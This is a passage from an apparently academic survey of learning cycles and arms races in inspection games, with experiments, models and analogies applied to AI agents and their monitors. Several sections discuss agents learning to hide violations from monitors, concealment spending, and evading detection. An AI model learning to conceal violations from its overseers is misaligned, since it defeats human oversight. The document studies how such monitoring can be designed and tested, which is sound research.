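Much of this work uses rock–paper–scissors. Each choice loses to one of the others, so somebody can always gain by switching, as in the inspection game. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) had 88 students play versions of the game in groups of eight. Each student played against the group's average choice and saw a coloured on-screen map of what every possible choice would earn.

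The games all had the same equilibrium of 25 per cent rock, 25 per cent paper and 50 per cent scissors. In the stable game, a win raises a player's payoff above the payoff for a tie by more than a loss lowers it, and the learning models that Cason and colleagues tested predict that cycles will die out. In the unstable game, a loss changes the payoff by more than a win does, and the cycles should persist. The inspection game falls between these two cases under replicator dynamics, because its orbits neither shrink nor grow.

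The students also differed in how they could change their choices. Some could do so at any moment, either instantly or at a limited speed, so that moving from one pure choice to another took ten seconds. Others chose in nine-second rounds, and some of these could make only pure choices. To count cycles, Cason and colleagues drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle of possible mixtures and counted how often the group's average crossed it. The table gives the average number of crossings in a three-minute period, first in the predicted direction and then against it.

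| How students adjusted | Stable game | Unstable game |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously, at limited speed | 9.3 and 0.9 | 8.3 and 0.0 |
| Continuously, instantly | 24.1 and 5.8 | 30.3 and 1.9 |
| In rounds, any mixture | 2.1 and 1.3 | 1.8 and 0.3 |
| In rounds, pure choices only | 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.2 |

The groups cycled in a statistically significant direction in every case except the stable game played in rounds. Cason and colleagues also tried a version of the unstable game that reversed which choice beat which. The groups then cycled the other way, with 8.5 crossings against 0.3, so the counting method can't have created the direction.

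The size of the cycles matched the theory less well. Cycles were larger in the unstable game, as predicted, but those in the stable game shrank over successive periods and then levelled off about 0.10 from the equilibrium instead of dying out. Cycles in the unstable game stayed well short of the edge of the triangle, where replicator dynamics would have taken them. The best fit was a rule called *perturbed best response*, under which players move towards their best choice but make mistakes. Cason and colleagues suspect that large steps kept the cycles going in the stable game.

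The averages also departed from the equilibrium. In the unstable game, students chose paper 28 to 34 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent, and they earned slightly more than the equilibrium payoff. The exact match between time average and equilibrium in the previous section depends on the learning rule, so an overseer can't count on it with people.

The missing cycles in the stable game with rounds led to a dispute. Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013), in *A Comment on “Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game”*, found two errors in the counting procedure. Correcting the errors did not change the result, but the rotation became significant when they also moved the inner end of the line from the equilibrium to a point near the groups' actual average. This move is reasonable because a group that circles its own average may not cross a line drawn from somewhere else. But they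 tried many positions on the same data, which makes a significant result easier to find. With pure choices only, the corrected count was 4.1 crossings one way and 3.3 the other.

A larger experiment gives better evidence that people cycle in rounds too. Wang and colleagues, whose 2014 study the previous section mentioned, had 360 students play 300 rounds in 60 groups of six. The computer paired them at random in each round, and they saw only their own result and their opponent's choice. For each round, the researchers measured the angle through which the group had turned around the centre of the triangle. (They left out one group whose members hardly ever changed their choice.)

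The students chose rock, paper and scissors 36, 33 and 32 per cent of the time, close to the equilibrium of one third each. These averages don't show that the groups also rotated in the predicted direction, on average once every 32 to 56 rounds, depending on how much a win paid. The rotation was significant at all five payoff levels and slightly faster in the second half of the game. It was too weak to show reliably in a single group, and after 300 rounds 11 of the 59 groups had, on balance, rotated in the opposite direction.

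Wang and colleagues traced the rotation to how students responded to winning and losing. Students who had won tended to repeat their choice. Those who had lost tended to switch to whatever would have beaten their opponent's last move, except at the lowest payoff for winning. A model using the measured frequencies of these responses predicted between 0.017 and 0.035 cycles per round at the five payoff levels, and the groups produced between 0.018 and 0.031. The model took its response frequencies from the same students, so it shows how their habits add up to a cycle but not why they have those habits. If students had responded only to their own last choice, there would have been almost no rotation.

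### Games with two opposing roles

Xu, Wang and Wang (2012), in *Periodic frequencies of the cycles in 2×2 games*, looked for cycles in games where one side gains from a match and the other from a mismatch. These games are much closer to the inspection game than rock–paper–scissors is, since everyone in rock–paper–scissors has the same role. Xu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Selten and Chmura, in which 864 people each played one of twelve such games for 200 rounds. Each group had four players on each side, and every round each player met a random opponent from the other side.

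The average rotation went in the predicted direction in all twelve games and was significant in eleven. Groups completed between 1.3 and 12 net cycles in 200 rounds. Cycles tended to be faster in the games where replicator dynamics predicted faster cycles. The absolute speed is a weaker test, because the length of the model's time unit depends on how quickly people learn.

The experiment also happens to test the previous section's claim that payoff amounts which depend only on the opponent's choice don't affect the path of learning. The twelve games form six pairs, and the two games in each pair differ only by such amounts. In five pairs, chance could explain the difference in the number of cycles, as with 10.1 and 9.0 in one pair. The exception was a pair with 8.2 and 12.0 cycles. These results support one of the steps the previous section used to turn the inspection game into a zero-sum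 game.

Xu and colleagues found no significant change in the width of the cycles between the first hundred rounds and the second. Under the multiplicative weights rule, a small cycle that takes 20 rounds would more than double in width each time around, so people do not learn by that rule alone. Forgetting and random mistakes could both keep the cycles from widening. Random choices may also keep the cycles from dying out, by moving a group away from the equilibrium whenever learning has brought it close.

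### Inspection games played for money

Rauhut and Junker's Leipzig experiment, described in the first section, used the inspection game. Two "inspectees" could steal from each other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspectee had an inspector, who spent 5 points to inspect and received 10 for catching a theft. An inspectee caught stealing lost 6 points in one half of the experiment and 25 in the other. The table shows the range of the middle half of the fifteen rates in each condition.

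| Condition | Theft rate (equilibrium) | Theft rate (observed) | Inspection rate (equilibrium) | Inspection rate (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light penalty, played first | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| Heavy penalty, played second | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| Heavy penalty, played first | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| Light penalty, played second | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

Neither side came close to a best response. With a heavy penalty and a 40 per cent inspection rate, a theft loses 5 points on average, but more than a third of the inspectees stole. With a light penalty and a 55 per cent inspection rate, a theft gains 1.7 points on average, but about a third did not steal.

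Rauhut and Junker compared the results with two kinds of simulated player. Both kinds estimated the other side's rate as a plain average of past rounds. One kind added random errors to this estimate and then chose the better action, while the other added them to the decision itself. Errors in the estimate alone never reproduced the observed combinations of theft and inspection. Errors in the decision did, when the errors had about as much weight as the calculated payoffs. Rauhut and Junker acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of noise they assumed. But like Cason and colleagues, who studied a different game, they conclude that people respond to payoffs in the right direction, though imprecisely.

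In the same simulations, the imprecision that made a heavy penalty effective also reduced cycling. When 1,000 inspectees and 1,000 inspectors made no errors, theft and inspection oscillated widely around their equilibrium rates. A small amount of noise made the swings much smaller, and more noise soon removed them. The students' own data can't confirm this, because each penalty lasted only 15 rounds and even the fastest groups in the games that Xu and colleagues analysed needed 17 rounds for a cycle.

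Rauhut's other experiments tested each side's incentives separately. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) used an experiment in Leipzig to test Tsebelis's prediction about heavier penalties. Crime fell, but Rauhut (2015) still counts the experiment as support for the prediction. The 2015 follow-up, with 200 subjects, strengthened the inspectors' incentives instead. Theft fell, as the equilibrium predicts, but inspections also rose. In both experiments, people responded to their opponent's incentives, as the theory predicts, but also to their own, which they would not do at equilibrium.

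*Inducing Good Behavior*, by Nosenzo, Offerman, Sefton and van der Veen, compares bonuses with fines in inspection games. In equilibrium, a bonus for compliance would increase violations if the overseer had to pay it. Suppose that the overseer in the running game pays the agent 1 whenever an inspection finds it complying. Inspecting a compliant agent now loses the overseer 2 instead of 1, so inspections are worthwhile only if violations are more common. The equilibrium violation rate rises from 0.20 to 0.33, and the inspection rate falls from 0.25 to 0.20. If people respond to their own incentives as strongly as Rauhut's subjects did, though, the bonus should do less harm than this, because it also gives the agent a direct reason to comply.

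### Deterrence that outlasts enforcement

The change in offending after a crackdown is the nearest thing to a measured cycle outside the laboratory. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman (1990) used the term *residual deterrence* for a reduction in offending that continues after intensive enforcement ends, and *deterrence decay* for its gradual disappearance.

Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, cite examples of deterrence from several fields. Bread manufacturers reduced their mark-ups after the US Department of Justice prosecuted price fixing. Paper mills committed fewer water pollution violations after the Environmental Protection Agency fined other mills nearby. Drink driving fell after police crackdowns. In Georgetown, a neighbourhood of Washington, the police cracked down on parking violations and street crime for six months. Arrests and fines rose sharply, and crime fell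 modestly. At least a month after the crackdown ended, residents still believed that offenders were more likely to be caught.

In the Leipzig experiment, by contrast, theft under the light penalty was higher in the sessions that had started with the heavy penalty. But unlike the people of Georgetown, those inspectees learned after every round whether their inspector had looked, so a false belief about inspections could not last long.

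Dilmé and Garrett explain residual deterrence without assuming that anyone makes mistakes. In their model, a regulator plays the inspection game against a new firm in each period. If the regulator did not inspect in the previous period, it must pay a start-up cost to inspect, for example to hire specialists or research an industry. Firms differ in how much they gain from an offence, and they see past convictions but not past inspections.

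Past convictions affect behaviour only because of the start-up cost. Firms infer from a conviction that the regulator has already paid to start inspecting and can continue cheaply. They think another inspection is likely, so fewer of them offend. The regulator may then stop inspecting, or it may continue despite catching few offenders, because if it stopped, it would have to pay the start-up cost again once offending recovered.

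Each period without a conviction then makes firms less worried, because an active regulator might have caught somebody. If 10 per cent of firms offend, each such period multiplies the odds that the regulator is active by 0.9, so a firm that starts out 50 per cent sure the regulator is active is only 26 per cent sure after ten periods. In the full model, this belief falls faster and faster. More firms offend as the perceived risk declines, which makes a period without a conviction stronger evidence that nobody is inspecting. Eventually offending returns to a baseline and stays there until the next conviction.

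At the baseline, the regulator must be indifferent between starting to inspect and waiting. If S is the start-up cost and δ is the weight that the regulator gives to the next period's payoffs relative to the present one's, this requires, in the notation of the running game:

baseline violation rate = (k + (1 − δ)S) / (r − δS)

With k = 1, r = 5 and δ = 0.99, the baseline is 0.20 when the start-up cost is 0, 0.34 when it is 2, and 0.51 when it is 3. Dilmé and Garrett show that a higher start-up cost also makes deterrence last longer after a conviction. But if the regulator is patient enough, the rise in the baseline outweighs the longer deterrence, and average offending increases. Long-lasting deterrence after a crackdown may therefore be a sign that the agency finds it hard to start inspecting.

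Their model also produces waves of offending without any learning rule. Firms update their beliefs, but they know the regulator's strategy throughout, and each wave begins with a conviction at an unpredictable time. A rise and fall in offences after a crackdown therefore doesn't show that two learners are adapting to each other.

Another explanation is that people give too much weight to recent events. Dilmé and Garrett cite a study by Chen (2016) of British military executions for desertion in the First World War. Executions seem to have slightly reduced desertion among English soldiers, even though a recent execution did not make the next deserter more likely to be executed. In a laboratory audit game by Kastlunger and colleagues (2009), people audited early complied more than those audited later. This fits the advice in the second section to make a few inspections early.

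Dilmé and Garrett suggest using the timing of convictions to distinguish the explanations. If the true inspection rate is constant and offenders merely overreact, convictions must become rarer immediately after a conviction, because there are fewer offenders to catch. In their own model, convictions could become rarer or more frequent, because there are fewer offenders but inspections are more likely. They argue that the rise in arrests in Georgetown counts against a purely psychological explanation.

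But the police in Georgetown had increased enforcement for six months, so arrests would have risen during that time whatever people believed. It is more interesting that residents still thought the risk was high after the crackdown. The hot stove effect, described in the second section, would also produce this belief. To distinguish it from Dilmé and Garrett's explanation, we would need to know whether the police were more likely to keep enforcing after an arrest.

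### Simulated enforcement

Some of the clearest oscillations in the enforcement literature come from computer models. Kim and Kim (1997) simulated Tsebelis's game and found oscillations so persistent that the equilibrium was a poor guide to behaviour. *Policy Making for a Mixed Strategy Game between Taxpayers and Tax Authorities* (2014 version) applied their model to tax evasion. Changing how the authority reacted to evasion reduced the oscillations, and setting a target for the inspection rate removed them. With a fixed target, the authority no longer responds to taxpayers, so only the taxpayers are still learning.

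Salomão and da Silva Rocha (2018), in *Environmental Policy Regulation and Corporate Compliance in a Spatial Evolutionary Game Model*, simulated auditors and polluting firms. When any auditor could visit any firm, both sides followed replicator dynamics and oscillated forever. In one run, 65 per cent of firms polluted illegally at the start. Auditors inspected more, and that share fell to about 5 per cent. Inspections then dropped to about 10 per cent, and the cycle started again. When firms and auditors had fixed locations and copied only their neighbours, the two sides could settle instead, depending on how much an inspection cost.

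The oscillations were largely built into these models' assumptions, so the models are not evidence that real tax offices or environmental agencies cycle. The spatial model still suggests a reason to collect local data. If neighbouring districts cycle at different times, their peaks and troughs will partly cancel in the national figures.

### From one adjustment to a cycle

A recent AI case resembles part of such a cycle but doesn't establish one. In July 2026, OpenAI described suspending an agent, changing how it monitored the agent and then restoring limited access. OpenAI tightened its policy after a problem and later partly relaxed it, as the audit office did in the travel-expenses example. But an organisation would do the same if it simply found a fault, repaired it and returned the system to service. A single adjustment has no direction of rotation to test, and it doesn't show whether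 the agent changed its behaviour because the monitoring had changed.

To show a cycle, OpenAI or any other overseer would need a dated record of every change to its threshold and of the violation rate before and after each one. It would have to measure violations by checking random actions at a constant rate, including actions that scored below the threshold, to avoid selective labels. The record would also have to include the agents' spending on concealment and the overseer's spending on detection, to rule out an arms race.

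The experiment by Wang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how long the record must be. Over 300 rounds, a typical group's net rotation was about as large as the variation between groups. If that variation was due to chance, a single group would need about 1,200 rounds, or 30 cycles, for its rotation to be two standard deviations from zero. An overseer that revised its threshold every quarter would take 300 years to complete that many rounds. Larger populations would need less time, because chance differences between individuals average out, and an overseer could also combine the records of many agents. A training run in which an agent and its monitor both update thousands of times could provide enough data by itself.

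## When the rules themselves evolve: recurrence or arms race

The game itself may change in the time it takes to record a cycle. The earlier sections mostly kept the payoffs g, p, k and r fixed while the two rates moved. But an audit office can shift its attention from one kind of claim to another, staff can think of new kinds of claim, and both sides can become more skilled.

Sometimes the rules only appear to change. In the running game, during the cycle that peaks at a violation rate of 0.40, the inspection rate rises from 0.09 to 0.48 and falls back, so the average value of a violation moves between +0.64 and −0.92. An agent that didn't know about the overseer would conclude that the rules were drifting. If we count the overseer as a player, the game stays fixed and only the players' choices change.

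### The changing rule as another player

*Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (Skoulakis, Fiez and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to much larger systems. It starts from a biological model in which several species compete as in rock–paper–scissors. Each species uses up the resources it depends on, so the payoffs change as some species become more common. The paper shows that the equation for the resources is itself a replicator equation, so the resources change exactly as if another player were choosing among them and gained by avoiding whichever species was most common. With that player included, the payoffs are fixed.

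An overseer's attention to a kind of conduct grows as more agents use it, and the agents' payoff from that conduct falls as attention grows. Both effects have the opposite sign to those of a resource, so the conflict between the two sides is the same and the same proof applies.

Suppose that the staff of a firm file three kinds of false claim. Invented mileage is worth 1.5 to the claimant, a padded meal is worth 1 and a duplicate receipt is worth 0.5. The penalty is 4, as before. The audit office can afford inspection rates that add up to 0.75, and it moves them towards the kinds that staff use most. Let xᵢ be the share of false claims that are of kind i, and yᵢ the rate at which the office inspects that kind. Then

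xᵢ′ = xᵢ(gᵢ − pyᵢ − A)

yᵢ′ = yᵢ(xᵢ − B)

A is the average net gain from a false claim, and B is the average of the three shares, weighted by the attention each kind receives.

A claimant sees his payoffs move whenever the office's attention moves. But each payoff is just an average of the fixed numbers in one row of this table:

| | Office inspects only mileage | Office inspects only meals | Office inspects only duplicates |
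|---|---|---|---|
| Invented mileage | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Padded meal | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Duplicate receipt | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

For example, if the office inspects each kind equally, at a rate of 0.25, an invented mileage claim brings (−1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5)/3 = 0.5, a padded meal brings 0, and a duplicate receipt brings −0.5. Mileage claims therefore become more common, and the office shifts its inspections toward them. Once it inspects mileage so often that the other kinds pay better, staff switch to padded meals and duplicate receipts, and the office eventually shifts its inspections to those.

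At the equilibrium, each kind makes up a third of the false claims. The inspection rates are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125, each equal to gᵢ/p, the break-even rate for that kind. The most lucrative kind of fraud is therefore no more common than the others, although the office inspects it at a higher rate.

### Returning without repeating

Skoulakis and colleagues prove that such a system is recurrent, like the fixed games in the fourth section. The proof is similar but uses a new constant of motion, a weighted sum of all the players' distances from their equilibrium. In a simulation with 100 players, each player's distance kept changing while the weighted sum stayed the same.

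With three kinds of claim, the path doesn't have to repeat exactly. Near the equilibrium, the movement combines two cycles, with periods of 9.9 and 13.9 time units. The cycles never line up perfectly, but after about 69 units the faster one has completed seven turns and the slower one five, so the office is almost back where it started.

The averages also behave as they do in a fixed game. Over time, the average shares approach one third each, and the average inspection rates approach 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125. These averages match the equilibrium of the time-averaged game, which replaces the shifting payoffs with their long-run averages. In that game, every kind of false claim has a net value of 0 at those inspection rates, so none is better than another.

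These results depend on several conditions:

- The players' interests must conflict completely after rescaling, meaning that some positive multiples of their payoffs always sum to zero. In the example, multiplying the office's payoffs by 3 balances the expected penalties. The unequal gains cause no difficulty, because we can treat them as a contest among the staff in which one claimant's advantage is another's disadvantage.
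- The game must have an equilibrium in which every kind of conduct remains in use. If invented mileage were worth 3.5, duplicate receipts would die out, and only the other two kinds would continue to cycle. The result about averages also requires this equilibrium to be the only one.
- Every player must follow replicator dynamics in continuous time, starting with some of every kind in use. In separate rounds, the swings can grow, as the fourth section explained.
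- The list of possible kinds must stay the same.

The first condition fails if the office relaxes its checks on whatever becomes common, reasoning that everybody does it. Both sides then share an interest in keeping inspections away from common conduct. One kind of fraud takes over, and the office spends its time looking for kinds of claims that nobody files.

Even when all the conditions hold, the system may return too slowly for anyone to observe. Skoulakis and colleagues simulated 64 connected players and displayed each player's behaviour as the colour of one pixel, choosing starting colours that formed a picture. A rough version reappeared within several hundred steps, but a clearer one took more than 100,000. The known upper bound on the expected waiting time grows exponentially with the number of players. An overseer with many agents and many thresholds could watch a recurrent system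 for years without seeing it return, so a long drift in one direction is weak evidence of an arms race.

### When the list of moves grows

Now suppose the staff discover a fourth kind of false claim, which the office does not inspect. It brings the full 1, while the others bring about 0 on average, so it spreads. The office eventually notices and adds this kind to its list.

If the office's inspection rates can still total only 0.75, it must spread them more thinly. At the new equilibrium, it inspects mileage at 0.3125, meals and the new kind at 0.1875 each, and duplicates at 0.0625. Every false claim now nets 0.25 instead of 0. To get back to 0, the office would need rates totaling 1.00, a third more than before.

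The recurrence theorem applies again to the game with four kinds, but with new averages. If staff keep finding new kinds, the theorem doesn't apply because the game keeps changing, and each new kind requires gᵢ/p more inspection just to keep the net value of fraud at zero.

Getting better at concealment in general has a similar effect. If the staff learn to disguise their claims so well that an inspector recognises only half of them, the required inspection rates double, to a total of 1.50 for the original three kinds. The office may then buy better tools, as in the first section's arms race example. An agent that trains against a monitor benefits whenever the monitor misses a violation, so it can learn to hide violations instead of complying.

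### Richardson's equations

Lewis Richardson studied the causes of the two world wars and proposed a model of how two rivals' spending on arms grows. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, restate it before adding delays. To apply it here, let C be the agent's spending on concealment and D the overseer's spending on detection:

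C′ = αD − aC + m

D′ = βC − bD + n

The *reaction* terms, α and β, measure how strongly each side responds to the other's spending. The *restraint* terms, a and b, measure how strongly the burden of its own spending holds it back. The constants m and n are the amounts by which each side would increase its spending if both were currently spending nothing. (In Richardson's model, they represent hostility between the countries.)

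Spending settles if the product of the restraint terms exceeds the product of the reaction terms (ab > αβ). To see why, suppose the overseer permanently raises D by 1. The agent eventually raises C by α/a, and the overseer responds by raising D by a further αβ/(ab). Each round of responses is smaller than the last if this fraction is below 1, and larger if it is above 1.

With a, b, m and n all equal to 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.8, the fraction is 0.4 and spending settles at C = 2.5 and D = 3. If both sides react twice as strongly, so that α = 1 and β = 1.6, the fraction is 1.6 and spending grows without limit. Starting from nothing, the two cases develop as follows:

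| Time | C and D, weaker reactions | C and D, stronger reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 and 1.5 | 2.4 and 2.9 |
| 4 | 1.9 and 2.3 | 6.4 and 8.0 |
| 8 | 2.4 and 2.8 | 24.8 and 31.3 |

In both cases, spending rises on both sides at first. An overseer that looked only at the first two time units could not easily tell whether spending would level off. It would need to see whether the increases were shrinking.

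The inspection game cycles because the two sides respond in opposite directions. The overseer inspects more when the agent violates more, and the agent then violates less. In Richardson's arms race model, each side arms more when the other does. Without a delay in their responses, two such rivals cannot oscillate around their equilibrium.

A delay can keep the two sides from settling. Faria and Martynyuk examine a version in which each side responds, after a delay, to both its own level and its rival's. For the case that settled above, their formula gives 0.96 time units as the longest delay that keeps the system stable. They correct an earlier calculation by Hill that allowed a delay three times as long. Beyond 0.96 units, the resting point is unstable, and the system begins to swing between high concealment with low detection and the reverse. Slow responses can therefore make a rivalry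 that would otherwise settle look much like an inspection cycle.

The model describes habit more than strategy. In Richardson's words, quoted by Faria and Martynyuk, people follow "their traditions, which are fixed, and their instincts, which are mechanical". The model's linear equations also leave out the limits on real spending. In the running game, no agent would sensibly spend more than 1 to hide a violation worth 1. Escalation must slow as it nears such a limit, unless the stakes grow too. The condition ab > αβ is therefore more useful for judging whether a small increase will set off larger ones than for predicting where an arms race will end.

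### Ranked strength and circling

Spending doesn't show whether either side is getting better. A detector may improve at catching this year's fraud while losing its ability to catch last year's. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to distinguish overall improvement from this kind of trade-off.

They consider games such as chess, in which both players have the same role. Let φ(v, w) be the result when version v of a program plays version w, with a positive number for a win by v. A game is *transitive* if every version has a rating f and the result is always the difference:

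φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a *transitive* game, a version that beats one opponent also beats every weaker one. A game is *cyclic* if every version's results average out to zero over all opponents, so that wins against some require losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. The rating f(v) is v's average result against all opponents, and the cyclic part is whatever the ratings don't explain. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) places real zero-sum games on a spectrum from purely transitive to purely cyclic. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses the same split in language-model alignment and proves that it is unique.

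Balduzzi and colleagues don't analyze games in which the two sides have different roles, as agents and overseers do. *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (2021) extends the split to any two-player game by giving each side its own ratings. For an inspection problem, we can write the result as an overall average, plus the agent's strength, minus the overseer's strength, plus a cyclic remainder that averages to zero for every version on either side.

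Suppose a firm saves three successive versions of an AI agent and of the monitor that checks it, then tests every version of the agent against every version of the monitor. The tables below give the percentage of violations that go undetected at two hypothetical firms.

| Firm A | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Monitor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| Agent 2 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Agent 3 | 30 | 70 | 50 |

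| Firm B | Monitor 1 | Monitor 2 | Monitor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Agent 2 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Agent 3 | 90 | 70 | 50 |

In both firms, half of all violations go undetected when an agent is paired with the monitor from the same period. Each new monitor catches more of the current agent's violations than the previous monitor did, and each new agent evades the current monitor more often than the previous agent did. The firms' tables differ only in the two cells that pair the oldest version of one side with the newest version of the other.

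In Firm A, every agent and every monitor has an average of 50, so no version is stronger overall and the game is purely cyclic. Monitor 3 has in effect forgotten how to catch Agent 1, missing 70 per cent of its violations. In Firm B, the agents' averages rise from 30 to 50 to 70, while the share that the monitors miss falls from 70 to 50 to 30. Both sides have made progress, and because these averages explain every cell, the game is purely transitive.

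A real firm would probably fall in between. If its results were halfway between the two tables, the agents' averages would be 40, 50 and 60. The agents would have improved by 10 points per version, and the other 10 points of each new agent's 20-point advantage would come from circling.

The average depends on which versions are included. Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that a ranking among the versions seen so far may be part of a cycle. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was simply better. Likewise, the two firms' tables would have been identical if they had stopped after two versions.

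The standard way to train a program for such games is *self-play*, in which each new version trains to beat the last one. This works well when the game is mostly transitive. Balduzzi and colleagues use the disc game to show how it fails otherwise. Each version is a point on a disc and beats any opponent less than half a turn anticlockwise of it. A program that always trains to beat its predecessor moves clockwise, winning at every step, and ends up where it started.

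They also compared self-play with three methods that train against a whole collection of earlier versions. In two games about dividing limited resources, self-play did worst when it kept only its latest version. When it kept all its earlier versions, it still did worst in one game but slightly outperformed two of the three methods in the other.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case of new moves appearing in training. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a room with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders gained a point whenever all of them were out of sight and lost a point whenever a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. Neither team received a reward for using objects. The hiders had some time to prepare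 before the seekers could move.

At first, the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls. Ten million games later, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.

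Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end at this point. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. This "surfing" worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along while holding the box beneath it. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built their shelter.

The researchers had not listed surfing among possible strategies, although their simulator had allowed it from the start. An overseer may have the same problem, because its list of forbidden actions covers only those it has thought of, while the agent can try anything the environment allows.

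The rewards gave little information about these stages. Baker and colleagues note that a steady reward can mean either that both teams are improving evenly or that neither is improving. A new skill doesn't always raise a team's reward. The hiders' reward kept falling after they learned to defend against surfing, probably because small teams often had too little time to lock every box. The researchers followed the stages by measuring how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

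The escalation also depended on the training setup. Agents trained with the smallest batches of data never learned to lock the ramps away, and fewer strategies appeared when the researchers varied the rooms less. Baker and colleagues thought the contest would probably not go beyond six stages unless the environment changed. This makes it a limited arms race, which stops when the players run out of new moves.

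*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested for progress more directly. The researchers used a language model to write programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, the model produced a new program to beat all the previous winners together. The researchers then tested the winners against human-written programs that had played no part in the training.

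After a single round against one fixed opponent, the programs were specialists. Collectively, they beat or matched 283 of 294 human-written programs, but a typical one beat only about 28 per cent. Over more rounds, the winners did better across the human-written set, which would not happen if they were cycling through the same strategies. Kumar and colleagues attribute the lack of cycling to the growing collection of past opponents. The same game may therefore produce cycling or progress depending on what the learners remember.

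### Testing against the past

Biologists use a similar test, the *time-shift experiment*. They freeze samples of bacteria, and of the viruses that infect them, at several points in time, then thaw them and expose each generation to opponents from its past, present and future. According to *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere*, comparing only contemporaries is likely to show little change in infection, because each new adaptation offsets one on the other side. The same problem arises with the two hypothetical firms, where the share of violations that go undetected stays at 50 per cent.

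In an arms race, infectivity and resistance keep increasing, so later generations do better against earlier opponents. In what biologists call *fluctuating selection*, each side does best against opponents from the recent past and worse against older ones. *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* reports that laboratory experiments with bacteria and viruses more often find arms races. On horse chestnut leaves, however, viruses were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse at infecting those from four months earlier.

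The surroundings can determine which pattern appears. Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, kept bacteria and viruses together in soil and found that mixing the populations shifted them from fluctuating selection to an arms race. They argue that mixing exposes the bacteria to more viruses and so favours broad resistance over resistance to a particular type. Agents that face many different monitors might similarly learn general methods of concealment, but the experiment is only suggestive, because bacteria adapt by mutation and selection, not individual learning.

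Variety within each side also helps to distinguish an arms race from cycling. *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution* explains that an arms race tends to leave little genetic variation because each successful mutation replaces its predecessors, while cycling preserves several types. ("Red Queen" means cycling here, though Kumar and colleagues use the term for continual adaptation in general.) The types in an arms race also tend to form a nested series, which *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* describes as one where each newer type can do everything an older one could and something more. The Core War programs also became more alike in behaviour across separate runs as they became more general.

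For an agent and an overseer, these differences suggest the following signs:

| Observation | Cycle | Arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Newest version against old opponents | Does well against recent ones but loses to some older ones | Does better the older the opponent |
| Spending on concealment and detection | Rises and falls back | Keeps rising on both sides |
| Agents' response to more inspection | Fewer violations | More effort to hide violations |
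| Kinds of violation | Old kinds return | New kinds keep appearing |
| Variety of methods in use | Persists | Falls as better methods replace others |
| Inspection needed to keep fraud unprofitable | Stays the same on average | Keeps growing |

No single row is enough to distinguish an arms race from recurrence. Spending also rises during part of a cycle, and a kind of violation that looks new may be an old one that the overseer had never inspected. The first row gives the strongest evidence because it measures ability directly, but the versions compared must be far enough apart for a full cycle to have passed.

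The test is practical for AI systems because a developer can save every version of an agent and its monitor. A tax authority can't bring back the taxpayers of ten years ago, but it can run its current detector on old returns and its old detector on current ones. To avoid selective labels, it must have kept a random sample of returns with the true answers.

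## How relative learning speed decides who leads

A developer that trains an agent and its monitor together also decides how often each one updates. That decision can change the outcome, even when the payoffs and possible moves stay the same. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024) makes this point about attackers and defenders of computer systems, for whom the outcome can vary dramatically with when each side may act and in what order.

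Suppose spammers rewrite their emails once a week. If the spam filter stays unchanged for months, they have time to find whatever gets past it, so its designer needs a filter that still works after they adapt. If the filter retrains every two hours, an email that gets through in the morning may fail by lunchtime, so the spammers need emails that still work after the filter adapts. A side that adapts much faster than the other is nearly always playing its best response, so the slower side in effect leads. Mathematicians call this large gap in speed a *separation of timescales*.

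### Slow and fast overseers

The spam example comes from *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021), in which both sides learn. The paper calls an overseer *proactive* if it updates more slowly than the agents and *reactive* if it updates faster. Time is divided into epochs, each with one update by the slower side followed by a fixed number of updates by the faster side. In the *overseer's equilibrium*, the overseer has chosen the rule that gives it the lowest loss once the agents have responded. In the *agents' equilibrium*, the agents have chosen the behavior that is best for them once the overseer has responded.

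Neither side knows the other's losses, so each must find its equilibrium by trial. The proactive overseer shifts its rule slightly in a random direction, waits for the agents to adapt and measures its loss. If the loss was high, it moves the rule in the opposite direction. The measured loss already includes the effect of the agents' response, so the overseer doesn't need to predict it. Zrnic and colleagues prove that the overseer's total regret over T epochs grows no faster than T^(3/4), provided that the epochs are long enough and its loss after the agents' response is convex (shaped like a bowl). At that rate, halving the average regret can take sixteen times as many epochs.

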